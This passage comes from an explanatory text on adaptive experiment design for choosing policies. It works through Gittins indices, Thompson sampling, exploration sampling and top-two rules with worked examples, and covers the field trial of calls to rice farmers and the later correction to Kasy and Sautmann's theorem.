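With 80 people left, the Beta(2,3) treatment still ranks above the Beta(6,6) one, but with 40 left the order reverses. Every treatment's index changes as the number of people left falls, even if nobody is receiving that treatment. This violates both the first and fourth conditions, so choosing the treatment with the highest index is not always optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with normally distributed outcomes and only two people left. One treatment has a posterior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 1/2. The index rule picks the second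 treatment if its mean is above 0.082, but the exact solution picks it only if its mean is above 0.116.

The loss from using an index instead of the exact plan is often small. Lattimore found the two almost indistinguishable for two treatments and short horizons. In simulations by Villar and colleagues, with 148 patients and success rates of 30% and 50%, the Gittins index rule produced 70.2 successes on average. Splitting patients equally produced 59.2, and giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74.

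Assigning people in waves causes a different problem, because the theorem covers a player who chooses one treatment, sees the result and then chooses again. A ministry that assigns 60 people together adds data on several treatments at once, and cannot use the first person's result to choose the second person's treatment.

Policy treatments are also not always independent. If two programmes both include interview coaching, results from one are evidence about the other. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) gives the example of a manager who tries out teams of new employees. Teams that share a member have related productivity, so the index solution for independent options does not apply.

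A final commitment doesn't always rule out an index. Scully and Terenin describe a problem called Pandora's box, in which a player pays to open boxes and finally takes one prize. Suppose one box is already open and holds a prize of 10. Two closed boxes each cost 1 to open. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. A box's index is the sure prize at which opening the box would just break even. This is 12 for A, because 1/2 × (14 − 12) = 1, and 13 for B. B has the higher index, and opening it first is optimal, with an expected net prize of 11.4, against 11.3 for opening A first.

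The index works there because the player must open a box before taking its prize. If the player may take a closed box, the theorem no longer holds. The ministry is in a similar position because at any stage it can roll out a treatment without testing it further. And if it cares only about policy regret, its payoff depends on which treatment looks best at the end, not on a sum of separate payoffs from each treatment.

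### Settling on the worse treatment for ever

Even where the theorem holds, an optimal player may never find the better treatment. Suppose one treatment is known to work half the time, and the other has a flat prior and a true success rate of 60%. With δ = 0.99, the new treatment's index falls to 0.567 after two straight failures and to 0.470 after three. This is below 0.5, so the player switches to the known treatment. Results from the known treatment add no information about the new one, so the index stays at 0.470 and the player never goes back. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and other unlucky sequences can also make the player abandon the better treatment.

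The same can happen when both rates are unknown. As the player keeps using one treatment, that treatment's index approaches its true success rate, while the other's index stays at the value it had after a run of unlucky results. Economists call this incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, proved that it can occur quite generally in discounted bandit problems.

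The player is right to abandon the new treatment after three failures. The posterior is then Beta(1,4), which leaves only a 6% chance that the new treatment is better than the known one. Another trial would lose an expected 0.3 successes immediately, and discounting reduces the value of anything learned for later people. Jacko points out that the result depends on this discounting, since Frank Kelly showed in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the index rule eventually identifies the better treatment. An index table for δ = 0.99 is suited to about 100 people, so a ministry planning for 10,000 should not use one.

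### Why a bandit player never needs to commit

A pure bandit player may end up using one treatment for ever but gains nothing by committing to it. A player who hasn't committed can still give the leading treatment to everyone left, but can also switch if the results turn bad, and so does at least as well on average as one who has committed.

For example, suppose the new scheme has had one success, the existing scheme has a known success rate of 1/2, and three people remain. Committing to the new scheme for all three gives 3 × 2/3 = 2 expected successes. If switching is allowed, the best plan still starts with the new scheme, but switches for the last person if the first two fail. Two failures have probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and switching then raises the last person's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, so being able to switch adds 1/60 to the expected number of successes.

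Jacko calculated exact results for trials of 120 to 2,400 people. For all four pairs of success rates considered, the dynamic-programming plan also lost fewer successes than designs that explored for a while and then mostly assigned the leading treatment.

In the bandit model, the planner has no reason to stop as long as outcomes are free to observe. The losses of participants on inferior treatments aren't a reason to stop, because the planner can give everyone the leading treatment and still record results. Stopping makes sense only if continuing has some downside, such as paying for follow-up interviews, employing staff to run several programmes at once or delaying the roll-out.

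### How fast the calculation grows

With k treatments and two possible outcomes, success or failure, each participant falls into one of 2k groups. A state records how many participants are in each group, so the number of possible states after n participants grows in proportion to n^(2k−1).

| Participants | 2 treatments | 3 treatments | 6 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 3,003 | 352,716 |
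| 100 | 176,851 | 97 million | 470 trillion |
| 1,000 | 168 million | 8.5 trillion | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

Doubling the sample multiplies the number of states by about 8 with two treatments, 32 with three and 2,048 with six.

Each added wave requires more computation because, from each state, the planner must consider every split of the next wave and every possible set of results. In Kasy and Sautmann's formula, the time for each wave after the first grows as (people so far × people in the next wave)^(2k−1). With three treatments and two waves of 100 people, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than three months.

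The optimal plan is much easier to compute when there are only two treatments. In 1964 a scientific computer could solve the problem for 25 people. Jacko solved it for 4,440 on an ordinary machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and reports running times of minutes for about 1,000 people, hours for 2,000 and days for 4,000. Jacko rightly calls it a myth that the exact solution cannot be computed for two treatments. But a ministry with three programmes and waves of several hundred people cannot work through every state, and Kasy and Sautmann's field experiment compared six treatments. They therefore used a simpler rule based on Thompson sampling, which uses only the current posterior to set the share of people who get each treatment in the next wave.

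## Assigning treatments by Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling sets the next person's odds of getting each treatment from the current posterior, without planning ahead. Thompson devised it in 1933 out of concern about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that it seems to have been the first adaptive design.

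The rule works as follows:

1. Draw one value at random from each treatment's posterior.
2. Give the next person the treatment with the highest draw.
3. Record the outcome and update that treatment's posterior.
4. Return to step 1 for the following person.

The draws in step 1 form one possible set of true success rates, sampled from the posterior. The probability that a treatment has the highest draw therefore equals its posterior probability of being the best. By choosing the treatment with the highest draw, the ministry assigns each treatment with that probability without having to calculate it.

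### One success and one failure

Suppose treatments A and B both start with flat priors and one person tries each. The person on A finds work and the person on B does not. A's posterior is then Beta(2,1), with density 2a, and B's is Beta(1,2), with density 2(1 − b). The probability that B's success rate is below some value a is 2a − a². Averaging this over A's posterior gives

P(A is better) = ∫₀¹ 2a(2a − a²) da = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

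The third person therefore gets A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. If the third person gets A, the fourth person's probability of getting A rises to 9/10 if the third finds work and falls to 7/10 otherwise.

Now suppose the third person is also the last. A's expected success rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so the best plan is to give A. Thompson sampling yields 5/6 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 1/3, or 0.61 expected successes instead of 0.67. The rule doesn't depend on how many people are still to come, so it explores as much at the end as it would with thousands left to treat.

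### Assigning a whole wave

The ministry's first wave produced 6 successes out of 20 for the grant, 9 for advice and 4 for reminders. With flat priors, advice has an 80.5% probability of being the best treatment, the grant 16.1% and reminders 3.4%. If the ministry made a separate draw for each of the next 100 people, the number assigned to advice would have a standard deviation of about 4.

Kasy and Sautmann remove most of this variation with a version they call expected Thompson sampling. The ministry multiplies each probability by the size of the wave and rounds down, which gives 80 people on advice, 16 on the grant and 3 on reminders. It assigns the one remaining person by lottery, with odds that keep each treatment's expected share equal to its original probability.

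After a large wave, Thompson sampling can assign almost everyone in the next wave to one treatment. Suppose the first wave had 400 people on each programme, with 120 successes for the grant, 160 for advice and 100 for reminders. The probability that advice is best would be about 99.85%, and about two of the 1,200 people in a second wave would get the grant. Kasy and Sautmann prove that as the first wave grows, the share of the second wave that gets the best treatment approaches 100%. Their own rule, exploration sampling, would split the second wave between the two leading treatments.

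### How little any rule can lose

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how well any assignment rule can do. Their theorem covers every rule whose in-sample regret grows more slowly than any power of n, the number of participants, whatever the true success rates. This condition excludes rules such as "always give advice", which do well only by luck. For yes/no outcomes, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state the bound in this form. If n(k) is the number of people who get an inferior treatment k, then as n grows,

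E[n(k)] / ln n ≥ 1 / K(θ(k), θ*) in the limit,

where θ(k) is the treatment's success rate, θ* is the best treatment's rate, and

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from a treatment with rate p rule out the rate q.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the grant's true success rate were slightly above 40%, making it the best programme. The chance that m people on the grant would still show a success rate near 30% is roughly e^(−m × K(0.3, 0.4)). If that happened and the rule stopped assigning the grant, the number of jobs lost would grow in proportion to n. The expected loss from this error is therefore proportional to n × e^(−mK), and keeping it small requires m to be at least about (ln n)/K. The ministry therefore has to keep testing a treatment that looks inferior, but less and less often.

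With success rates of 30%, 40% and 25%, K is 0.0216 for the grant and 0.0499 for reminders. For 10,000 participants, the bound suggests assigning about 426 people to the grant and 185 to reminders, for a loss of about 70 jobs. An equal split would lose 833 jobs. With 100,000 participants, the losses would be about 88 jobs under the bound and 8,333 under an equal split. These numbers are only a guide, because the theorem concerns the limit as n grows.

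Thompson sampling comes close to the bound without using the formula. After m people have received the grant, the chance that a draw from its posterior exceeds 0.40 is roughly e^(−mK). Once m reaches (ln n)/K, that chance is about 1 in n for each new participant, so very few of the remaining participants get the grant.

Researchers did not turn this argument into a proof until 2012. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gave a logarithmic bound for any finite number of participants, and Kaufmann and colleagues then proved that the rule attains the Lai–Robbins limit for yes/no outcomes. The hard part is showing that the best treatment recovers if its early results are poor by chance. It usually does, because a treatment with few participants has a wide posterior, which still produces some high draws.

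For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ and a gap of Δ, the bound on the number of people who get the worse treatment is 2σ²(ln n)/Δ². Han (2026) proved in *Thompson sampling* that the number approaches this figure in a typical run, not just on average over many runs. Halving the gap puts four times as many people on the worse treatment but doubles the total loss, since each of them loses half as much.

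The main alternatives to Thompson sampling are upper-confidence-bound rules, which calculate the highest plausible success rate for each treatment given the data and assign the next person to the treatment where that rate is highest. In KL-UCB, one of the best of these rules, that rate is the largest x for which n(k) × K(observed rate, x) is at most ln t + ln ln n, where t is the number of people so far. After the ministry's first wave, with 10,000 participants planned, the bounds are about 0.81 for advice, 0.69 for the grant and 0.59 for reminders, so the next person is certain to get advice. KL-UCB also attains the Lai–Robbins limit, though Thompson sampling did better in simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues. The bigger drawback for a ministry is that these rules do not randomise, so a whole wave would get the same programme, and caseworkers who could predict the next assignment could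 choose whom to enrol.

### When early luck decides

By the Lai–Robbins figures, increasing the experiment from 10,000 to 100,000 people would give the grant to only about 107 more people. This is why low in-sample regret slows the final choice in very large experiments, as Bubeck and colleagues proved.

A different problem in smaller experiments is that early results can strongly favour the wrong treatment. Suppose A's true success rate is 40% and B's is 30%, and one person tries each. The chance that A succeeds and B fails is 28%, and the chance of the reverse is 18%. In either case, Thompson sampling gives the apparent winner to the next person with probability 5/6, although the result is weak evidence.

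Even with a larger first wave, the worse programme often has more successes when the true success rates are close. If 20 people get the grant and 20 get reminders, with true rates of 30% and 25%, reminders will have more successes about 30% of the time. Thompson sampling then assigns most people in the second wave to the worse programme. With advice and reminders, whose rates differ by 15 points, the worse programme has more successes about 12% of the time.

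Logarithmic bounds are of little use when the gap between treatments is small. For two treatments, *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* bounds the regret by a constant multiple of (ln n)/Δ + 1/Δ³. When the gap Δ is two percentage points, the second term alone is 125,000 before applying the constant, whereas giving the worse treatment to all 10,000 participants would lose only 200 jobs.

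*Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (Wager and Xu, 2022) studies small gaps by setting the gap to δ/√n, where δ is a constant and n is the number of people in the experiment. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, then at δ = 2 the gap equals one standard error of the difference in an evenly split trial of n people. The problem therefore stays equally hard as n grows. In the limit, the shares and results follow a diffusion, a continuous random process that researchers can simulate directly. With this shrinking gap, regret grows like √n instead of ln n.

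Wager and Xu simulated this limit 100,000 times for several values of δ, using a version of Thompson sampling with an uninformative prior. Most runs had fairly low regret, but a second cluster had nearly the highest regret possible. In those runs, the rule settled on the worse treatment almost immediately and assigned the better one only rarely. Average regret would hide this second cluster, which matters more to a ministry that runs one experiment than to a web company that runs thousands.

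They also proved that, in a choice between an unknown treatment and one with a known payoff, the probability of assigning the unknown treatment swings arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 early in the limiting process, however large δ is. The swings are less extreme in a real experiment because it enrols people in discrete steps.

An informative prior reduces these swings but increases regret. For every gap that Wager and Xu plotted, average regret was lower with a less informative prior. With an informative prior on the scale of the gap, regret stays above a fixed level however large δ becomes, because the rule cannot drop a bad treatment quickly enough. They suggest that a planner who knows the gap's rough size may do best to ignore it when setting the prior for Thompson sampling. This is consistent with the case for informed priors elsewhere, because Thompson sampling is not the optimal plan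 for any prior in these experiments, so a more accurate prior need not improve it. The ministry can still use its informed prior when it chooses what to roll out.

When two or more treatments are tied for best, the share of participants each one gets remains unpredictable even in very large experiments. Han proved that these shares do not settle at fixed values, and that their distribution over repeated experiments approaches a limit that depends only on the number of tied treatments. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments of 10,000 participants each. If one treatment does badly early on by chance, it gets few new participants, so its average is slow to recover.

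A tie doesn't harm participants, since they do equally well on either treatment. But *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that it matters for estimating the success rates afterwards, because the usual confidence intervals can fail when the shares of participants assigned to each treatment are this unstable.

### Making the shares less extreme

Several modifications pull the shares back towards an equal split. The table applies some of them to the ministry's first wave.

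| Rule for the second wave | Advice | Cash grant | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Minimum share of 10% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Probabilities to the power 1/2 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| 50% prior on no difference | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| 75% prior on no difference | 39% | 31% | 30% |

The simplest change is a burn-in, an initial period of equal assignment. In simulated trials with 200 patients, *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (2021) found that Thompson's rule averaged up to 94.4 successes, while the least successful adaptive rule averaged 85.6. Waiting for results from the first 30 patients before adapting reduced successes only slightly, and the paper recommends this delay to reduce the risk of sending more patients to the worse treatment. A burn-in does not affect later swings in the assignment shares, though these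 get smaller as data accumulate.

A minimum share guarantees data on every treatment, but the number of jobs lost grows in proportion to the number of participants. If the grant and reminders each get at least 10% of participants, the ministry loses at least 250 jobs in an experiment with 10,000 people, compared with about 70 at the Lai–Robbins bound. With 100,000 people, it loses at least 2,500, compared with about 88. A minimum share therefore suits an experiment that will end soon.

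Another option is to raise each probability to a power c between 0 and 1 and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. For two treatments with probabilities p and 1 − p, the first treatment's share becomes

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c).

Setting c = 0 gives an equal split and c = 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling. With c = 1/2, a probability of 5/6 becomes a share of 69%. The losing treatments' shares still approach zero, so regret remains logarithmic, but in the long run roughly twice as many people get those treatments as under ordinary Thompson sampling. *Stable Thompson Sampling* instead inflates the posterior variance before drawing from it. By Han's formula, doubling the variance also doubles the long-run number of people given the losing treatments.

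Pawel and Held (2026), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, object that such adjustments are ad hoc, since a capped probability is no longer anyone's posterior. They change the prior instead, giving some probability to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally effective. For two treatments, the share assigned to A is

P(A is better) + ½ × P(no difference),

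with both probabilities taken from the posterior. If A has a 20% chance of being better, B has a 30% chance and there is a 50% chance of no difference, A's share is 45%.

We can return to the case of one success on A and one failure on B, now with a 50% prior on no difference. With flat priors on the success rates, these results have probability 1/6 if both treatments share one rate and 1/4 if each has its own. The posterior probability of no difference is therefore (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/4) = 0.4, and A's share is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 70%. With a 75% prior on no difference, A's share is 61%.

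Unlike a minimum share, this method lets the shares of inferior treatments approach zero when the evidence for a difference is strong. If the treatments are equally good, the shares approach an equal split. Pawel and Held proved this for normally distributed outcomes. When they simulated equally good treatments, ordinary Thompson sampling produced assignment probabilities spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at every sample size.

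They also simulated trials with a success rate of 25% for the control and 25%, 35% or 45% for the main treatment. A 75% prior on no difference performed much like Thompson sampling with limits of 10% and 90% and a power that rises from near 0 to 1/2 during the trial. Compared with ordinary Thompson sampling, both gave less biased estimates and fewer false positives, and put most patients on the worse treatment in fewer trials. They also produced fewer successes, though usually more than an equal split. When the gap was 20 points, ordinary Thompson sampling was often less likely than equal randomisation to favour the worse treatment, so these changes are most useful when the ministry expects small effects.

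The new method is more coherent than the older fixes, but the ministry must still choose a prior probability that all the programmes have exactly the same effect. Few officials believe there is a 75% chance of this for three quite different programmes. The result is also sensitive to the prior for the case where the programmes do differ. Flat priors lead the ministry to expect larger differences than its observed rates of 30%, 45% and 20% show, so a 50% prior on no difference rises to 70%, even though the true rates differ. More realistic priors would reduce this effect. The protection can also fail with three or more treatments. If two are equally good and the third is clearly worse, the data will eventually rule out the hypothesis that all three are equal, and the split between the two best will become as unstable as before.

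## Assigning treatments when only the final choice matters

Thompson sampling gathers little evidence about the leading treatment's rivals, so a ministry that cares only about policy regret should move some participants from the leader to its closest rivals. Kasy and Sautmann designed exploration sampling to do this. Before each wave, the ministry calculates p(k), the posterior probability that treatment k is the best, as it would for Thompson sampling. It then gives each treatment a share of the wave proportional to

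p(k) × (1 − p(k)).

Suppose three treatments have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the best. Multiplying each probability by one minus itself gives 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.46, so the treatments receive about 46%, 35% and 20% of participants. Thompson sampling would give the leading treatment 70%.

Under this rule, no treatment gets more than half of a wave. If the leader's probability is p, the other treatments' probabilities add up to 1 − p. Each of them therefore has a probability p(k) of at most 1 − p, which makes 1 − p(k) at least p. The products p(k) × (1 − p(k)) for the other treatments then add up to at least p × (1 − p), which is the leader's product.

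With two treatments, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, and both products equal p × (1 − p), so the rule splits every wave equally whatever the results so far. A ministry with two programmes can therefore assign equal numbers of people to each, or assign somewhat more to the programme with the more variable outcomes, as Neyman allocation does.

The formula comes from a small change to Thompson sampling. Suppose the ministry assigns people one at a time and redraws whenever a draw repeats the previous person's treatment. After someone gets treatment j, the next person gets a different treatment k with probability p(k)/(1 − p(j)). If each treatment j's share is proportional to p(j) × (1 − p(j)), switches from j to k occur in proportion to p(j) × p(k). Switches from k to j are equally common, so the shares stay constant from one person to the next.

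The calculation is easy to do by simulation. The ministry draws several thousand sets of success rates from the posterior and counts how often each treatment is best. If the programmes differ in cost, it subtracts each programme's cost from its draws before comparing them. The same procedure works for other outcomes, such as earnings, as long as the ministry can draw from the posterior.

### A leader, a challenger and a coin

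Exploration sampling is closely related to a family of rules that Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposed for finding the best treatment quickly. One of them, top-two Thompson sampling, works like this:

1. Draw a treatment as in ordinary Thompson sampling. This is the leader.
2. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, give the next person the leader.
3. If it lands tails, keep drawing until a different treatment comes up. This is the challenger, and the next person gets it.

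If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the coin is fair, the shares are 48%, 34% and 18%, almost the same as under exploration sampling. Top-two probability sampling is a simpler version in which the leader is always the treatment with the highest probability and the challenger the one with the second highest, instead of both being drawn at random.

The table applies these rules to the ministry's first wave of 60, after which advice had an 80.5% probability of being the best programme.

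| Rule for the second wave | Advice | Cash grant | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Exploration sampling | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Top-two probability sampling | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Kasy and Sautmann argue that Russo's approach is less suited to experiments run in waves because it assigns a whole wave to two treatments, and because the shares change sharply early on, while the leading treatment is still uncertain. This objection is fair for top-two probability sampling, but top-two Thompson sampling spreads a wave across all the treatments, and a ministry would notice little difference between it and exploration sampling.

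Russo tested the top-two rules on five treatments with success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. When a fair coin decided between the top two candidates, the rules reached a given posterior confidence in the best treatment with fewer than half the observations that an equal split needed. Ordinary Thompson sampling did about as well as the top-two version at low levels of confidence, but needed over 60% more observations to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%.

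The coin's bias determines what share of people get the best treatment in the long run. A fair coin gives it to half of them, and Qin and Russo later let the bias depend on the costs of experimenting. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues showed in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (2022) that the method also works when the leader is the treatment with the highest average so far, rather than one picked by a random draw.

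### Balancing the evidence against each rival

In a long experiment, exploration sampling and the top-two rules with a fair coin all end up giving half the participants the best treatment and dividing the rest so that the evidence against every inferior treatment grows at the same rate.

To see why this is a good division, suppose outcomes are normally distributed and treatment 1 is the best. A share w(1) of the n participants get it, and a share w(j) get treatment j, whose mean is lower by Δ(j). The standard deviations are σ(1) and σ(j). The difference between the two observed averages has variance (σ(1)²/w(1) + σ(j)²/w(j))/n, so the chance that treatment j has the higher average is roughly e^(−n × G(j)), where

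G(j) = Δ(j)² / [2 × (σ(1)²/w(1) + σ(j)²/w(j))].

In a large experiment, nearly all the risk of a wrong choice comes from the inferior treatment with the smallest G. If two inferior treatments have G values of 0.02 and 0.04, the risks of choosing them with 500 participants are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million. Moving people from the treatment with the larger G to the one with the smaller G reduces the total risk until the two values are equal. The best division therefore makes G(j) the same for every inferior treatment, which is the balance condition. Policy regret multiplies each risk by the size of the loss. Since that size doesn't change with n, the same division makes regret fall fastest.

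Take three treatments with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a variance of 1, and give half the participants the best one. The balance condition is

0.5² / (2 + 1/w(2)) = 1² / (2 + 1/w(3)), with w(2) + w(3) = 0.5.

This reduces to 3w(2)² + w(2) − 1 = 0, so w(2) = (√13 − 1)/6, or 0.434. The shares are about 50%, 43% and 7%. The worst treatment needs few people because it's so far behind. G is then 0.029 for both inferior treatments. Under an equal split it is 0.021 for the middle treatment and 0.083 for the worst, so the equal split gathers far more evidence than necessary against the worst treatment and needs about 39% more people to reach the same n × G for the middle one.

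For the ministry's true success rates of 40%, 30% and 25%, the same calculation assigns about 50% of people to advice, 40% to the grant and 10% to reminders. An equal split would need about a third more people. Yes/no outcomes aren't normally distributed, but the normal formula is a good approximation when the gaps are small. In *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*, Shin, Broadie and Zeevi checked it on pairs of yes/no treatments. The formula's shares achieved 97% of the best possible rate when the success rates differed by 30 points, and 99.9% when they differed by 3.

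Exploration sampling doesn't require anyone to solve these equations. If too many people have had reminders, the probability that reminders are best falls much faster than the probability that the grant is. Reminders' share of later waves then drops to almost nothing until the grant's probability has fallen to a similar level. For example, when the treatments' probabilities of being best are 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, their shares are 50%, 45% and 5%.

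Giving half the participants the best treatment is convenient but not quite optimal. In 2004 Glynn and Juneja worked out the fixed shares that make the chance of a wrong choice fall fastest, for a planner who already knows every treatment's distribution. For normal outcomes, their solution combines the balance condition with a second equation, which Shin and colleagues restate as

(w(1)/σ(1))² = the sum of (w(j)/σ(j))² over the inferior treatments.

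Adding one person to the best treatment improves every comparison, so each inferior treatment j can give up (w(j)/σ(j))² ÷ (w(1)/σ(1))² of a person without any loss of evidence. The change is worth making if these reductions add up to more than one person, and at the best division they add up to exactly one.

In the example with means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the optimal shares are 47%, 46% and 7%, and fixing the best treatment's share at one half slows the rate by only 0.4%. The loss is larger when many rivals are equally close. With ten treatments, nine of them equally inferior, the best one should get only 25% of participants, and fixing its share at 50% means the experiment needs 25% more people. An equal split needs exactly as many people as exploration sampling here, because no rival needs more participants than another. As the number of rivals grows, the increase in people needed approaches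 100%. Russo proved that with a fair coin it can never exceed 100% when the measure is posterior confidence.

The balance condition describes large experiments and can be a poor guide in small ones. Suppose the experiment with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 has 100 people. The balanced shares lead to a wrong choice about 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for an equal split. But half of the mistakes under the balanced shares select the worst treatment, which an equal split almost never does. Expected policy regret is therefore slightly higher under the balanced shares, at about 0.012 compared with 0.010. With 200 people, the balanced shares have about half the regret of an equal split.

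A planner could also estimate the means and plug the estimates into Glynn and Juneja's equations. Russo quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who warned in 1975 that this approach treats an estimate from a few observations "with as much respect as that based on many observations". Suppose the ministry's first wave had produced 9, 9 and 8 successes among the 20 people in each programme. A planner using the equations would assign nearly everyone to the two tied programmes, as though the third were certainly worse. Exploration sampling would still give the third programme about a quarter of the next wave.

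### Simulations based on three field experiments

Kasy and Sautmann compared exploration sampling with Thompson sampling and an equal split in 100,000 simulated experiments for each of several designs. They took the sample sizes and success rates from three published studies, whose treatments Kasy (2026) describes in the lecture slides *Experiments for policy choice*. One study varied the price of a water disinfectant in Zambia. Another offered people in Bangladesh cash, credit or information to encourage seasonal migration. The third varied the price of malaria tablets, with and without a free test.

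In the Zambian case with ten waves, average policy regret was 0.0008 under exploration sampling, 0.0013 under Thompson sampling and 0.0051 under an equal split. The table shows such figures as successes lost per 10,000 people in the roll-out.

| Source of the success rates | Participants | Waves | Exploration sampling | Thompson sampling | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water disinfectant | about 1,000 | 2 | 17 | 22 | 51 |
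| | | 10 | 8 | 13 | 51 |
| Seasonal migration | about 1,870 | 2 | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| | | 10 | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Malaria tablets | about 2,160 | 2 | 70 | 74 | 86 |
| | | 10 | 60 | 61 | 85 |

Adapting at all matters more here than which of the two adaptive rules is used. Revising the assignment just once, after the first of two waves, cuts regret by two-thirds in the disinfectant case and by just under a fifth in the others. The disinfectant case benefits most because its success rates are evenly spread, so experimenters can soon identify the poor treatments. Adapting helps less in the migration case because two treatments are clearly better than the rest but very close to each other.

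Participants do worse under exploration sampling than under Thompson sampling. In the disinfectant case with ten waves, their average regret was 7.0 points under exploration sampling and 4.2 under Thompson sampling, a difference of about 28 successes among 1,000 people. Exploration sampling's better final choice adds about 5 successes per 10,000 people in the roll-out, so it produces more successes in total only if the roll-out covers more than about 57,000 people. In a case like this, a ministry that expects to reach 10,000 people and counts everyone equally should prefer Thompson sampling.

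The simulations also use each study's observed averages as the true success rates. Sampling error tends to spread observed averages out, so the true success rates were probably closer together than the simulated ones. The gains from adapting could therefore be smaller in practice than in the simulations.

### Choosing how to call rice farmers

Kasy and Sautmann also used exploration sampling in the field. Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that gives farmers advice by phone, wanted to enrol rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha through automated calls. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered five questions. The charity compared six ways of calling, which combined two times of day with three options for a text message beforehand (one hour ahead, up to 24 hours ahead, or none).

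The charity set aside 10,000 phone numbers and began calling them in June 2019, in 17 waves, nearly all of which had 600 numbers. A new wave began every other day. The researchers started from flat priors and recalculated the shares after each wave.

| Call | Numbers called | Success rate | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am, text 1 hour ahead | 3,931 | 19.3% | 0.754 |
| 6:30 pm, text 24 hours ahead | 1,485 | 18.0% | 0.126 |
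| 10 am, text 24 hours ahead | 2,234 | 17.9% | 0.073 |
| 6:30 pm, text 1 hour ahead | 1,081 | 16.8% | 0.027 |
| 10 am, no text | 903 | 16.1% | 0.009 |
| 6:30 pm, no text | 366 | 14.5% | 0.011 |

The morning call with a text an hour earlier led from the second wave onwards. It went to 39% of the farmers, while the least successful call went to under 4%. The overall success rate was 18.04%. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that splitting the farmers equally among the calls would have achieved 17.15%, or about 89 fewer completed calls.

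After 10,000 calls, there was still a one-in-four chance that another method was better than the leading one. But under these posteriors, the expected loss from rolling out the leading method was less than 0.2 percentage points.

The experiment shows that a small organisation can run the procedure on a two-day cycle. It can't show that exploration sampling led to a better choice than an equal split would have, because the charity ran only one experiment and nobody knows the true success rates.

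### The theorem and its correction

Kasy and Sautmann's original article also contained a theorem that, in experiments with many waves, half the participants end up with the best treatment and the others' shares satisfy the balance condition. It also stated that expected policy regret then falls exponentially, at the fastest rate possible for any rule that gives half the participants the best treatment. Expected policy regret here is a frequentist average over many repetitions of the experiment with the true success rates held fixed.

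Within months, Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, showed that the claim about regret is false. They also found and repaired gaps in the proofs about the shares. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*, accepted the criticism and published a new version of the theorem.

The proof's mistake was to infer the rate for regret from the behaviour of the shares. The correction gives a counterexample. Suppose that, in an experiment of T waves, a rule has a 1/T chance of giving everyone the worst treatment throughout and otherwise uses the ideal shares. Suppose also that the worst treatment does better than the prior predicts for an untried one. In the rare runs where everyone gets the worst treatment, the planner sees good results for it and no results for the others, and so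 rolls it out. As T grows, the shares still converge in probability to the ideal ones, but the chance of a wrong choice is about 1/T, which falls much more slowly than exponentially. Rare failures can therefore account for most of the expected regret, even when a rule behaves well in typical runs.

The original proof also contained a smaller mistake: it treated two different divergences as the same. For yes/no outcomes, the chance of misleading data depends on the divergence K(x, θ), where θ is the true rate and x is the rate in the data, but the posterior probability of a wrong hypothesis depends on K(θ, x). The two are equal for normal outcomes with a known variance, and they are often close for success rates: K(0.3, 0.4) is 0.0216 and K(0.4, 0.3) is 0.0226. The ideal shares for the two purposes therefore differ slightly.

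Ariu and colleagues used a 2016 result by Carpentier and Locatelli to show that a better proof could not fix the claim. The result considers k problems with k treatments each, where a different treatment is best in each problem. Under any assignment rule, regret on at least one of these problems falls no faster than 800/ln k times the claimed rate. This contradicts the theorem only if there are more than e⁸⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁷, treatments. In their correction, Kasy and Sautmann point this out but add that counterexamples with fewer treatments presumably exist.

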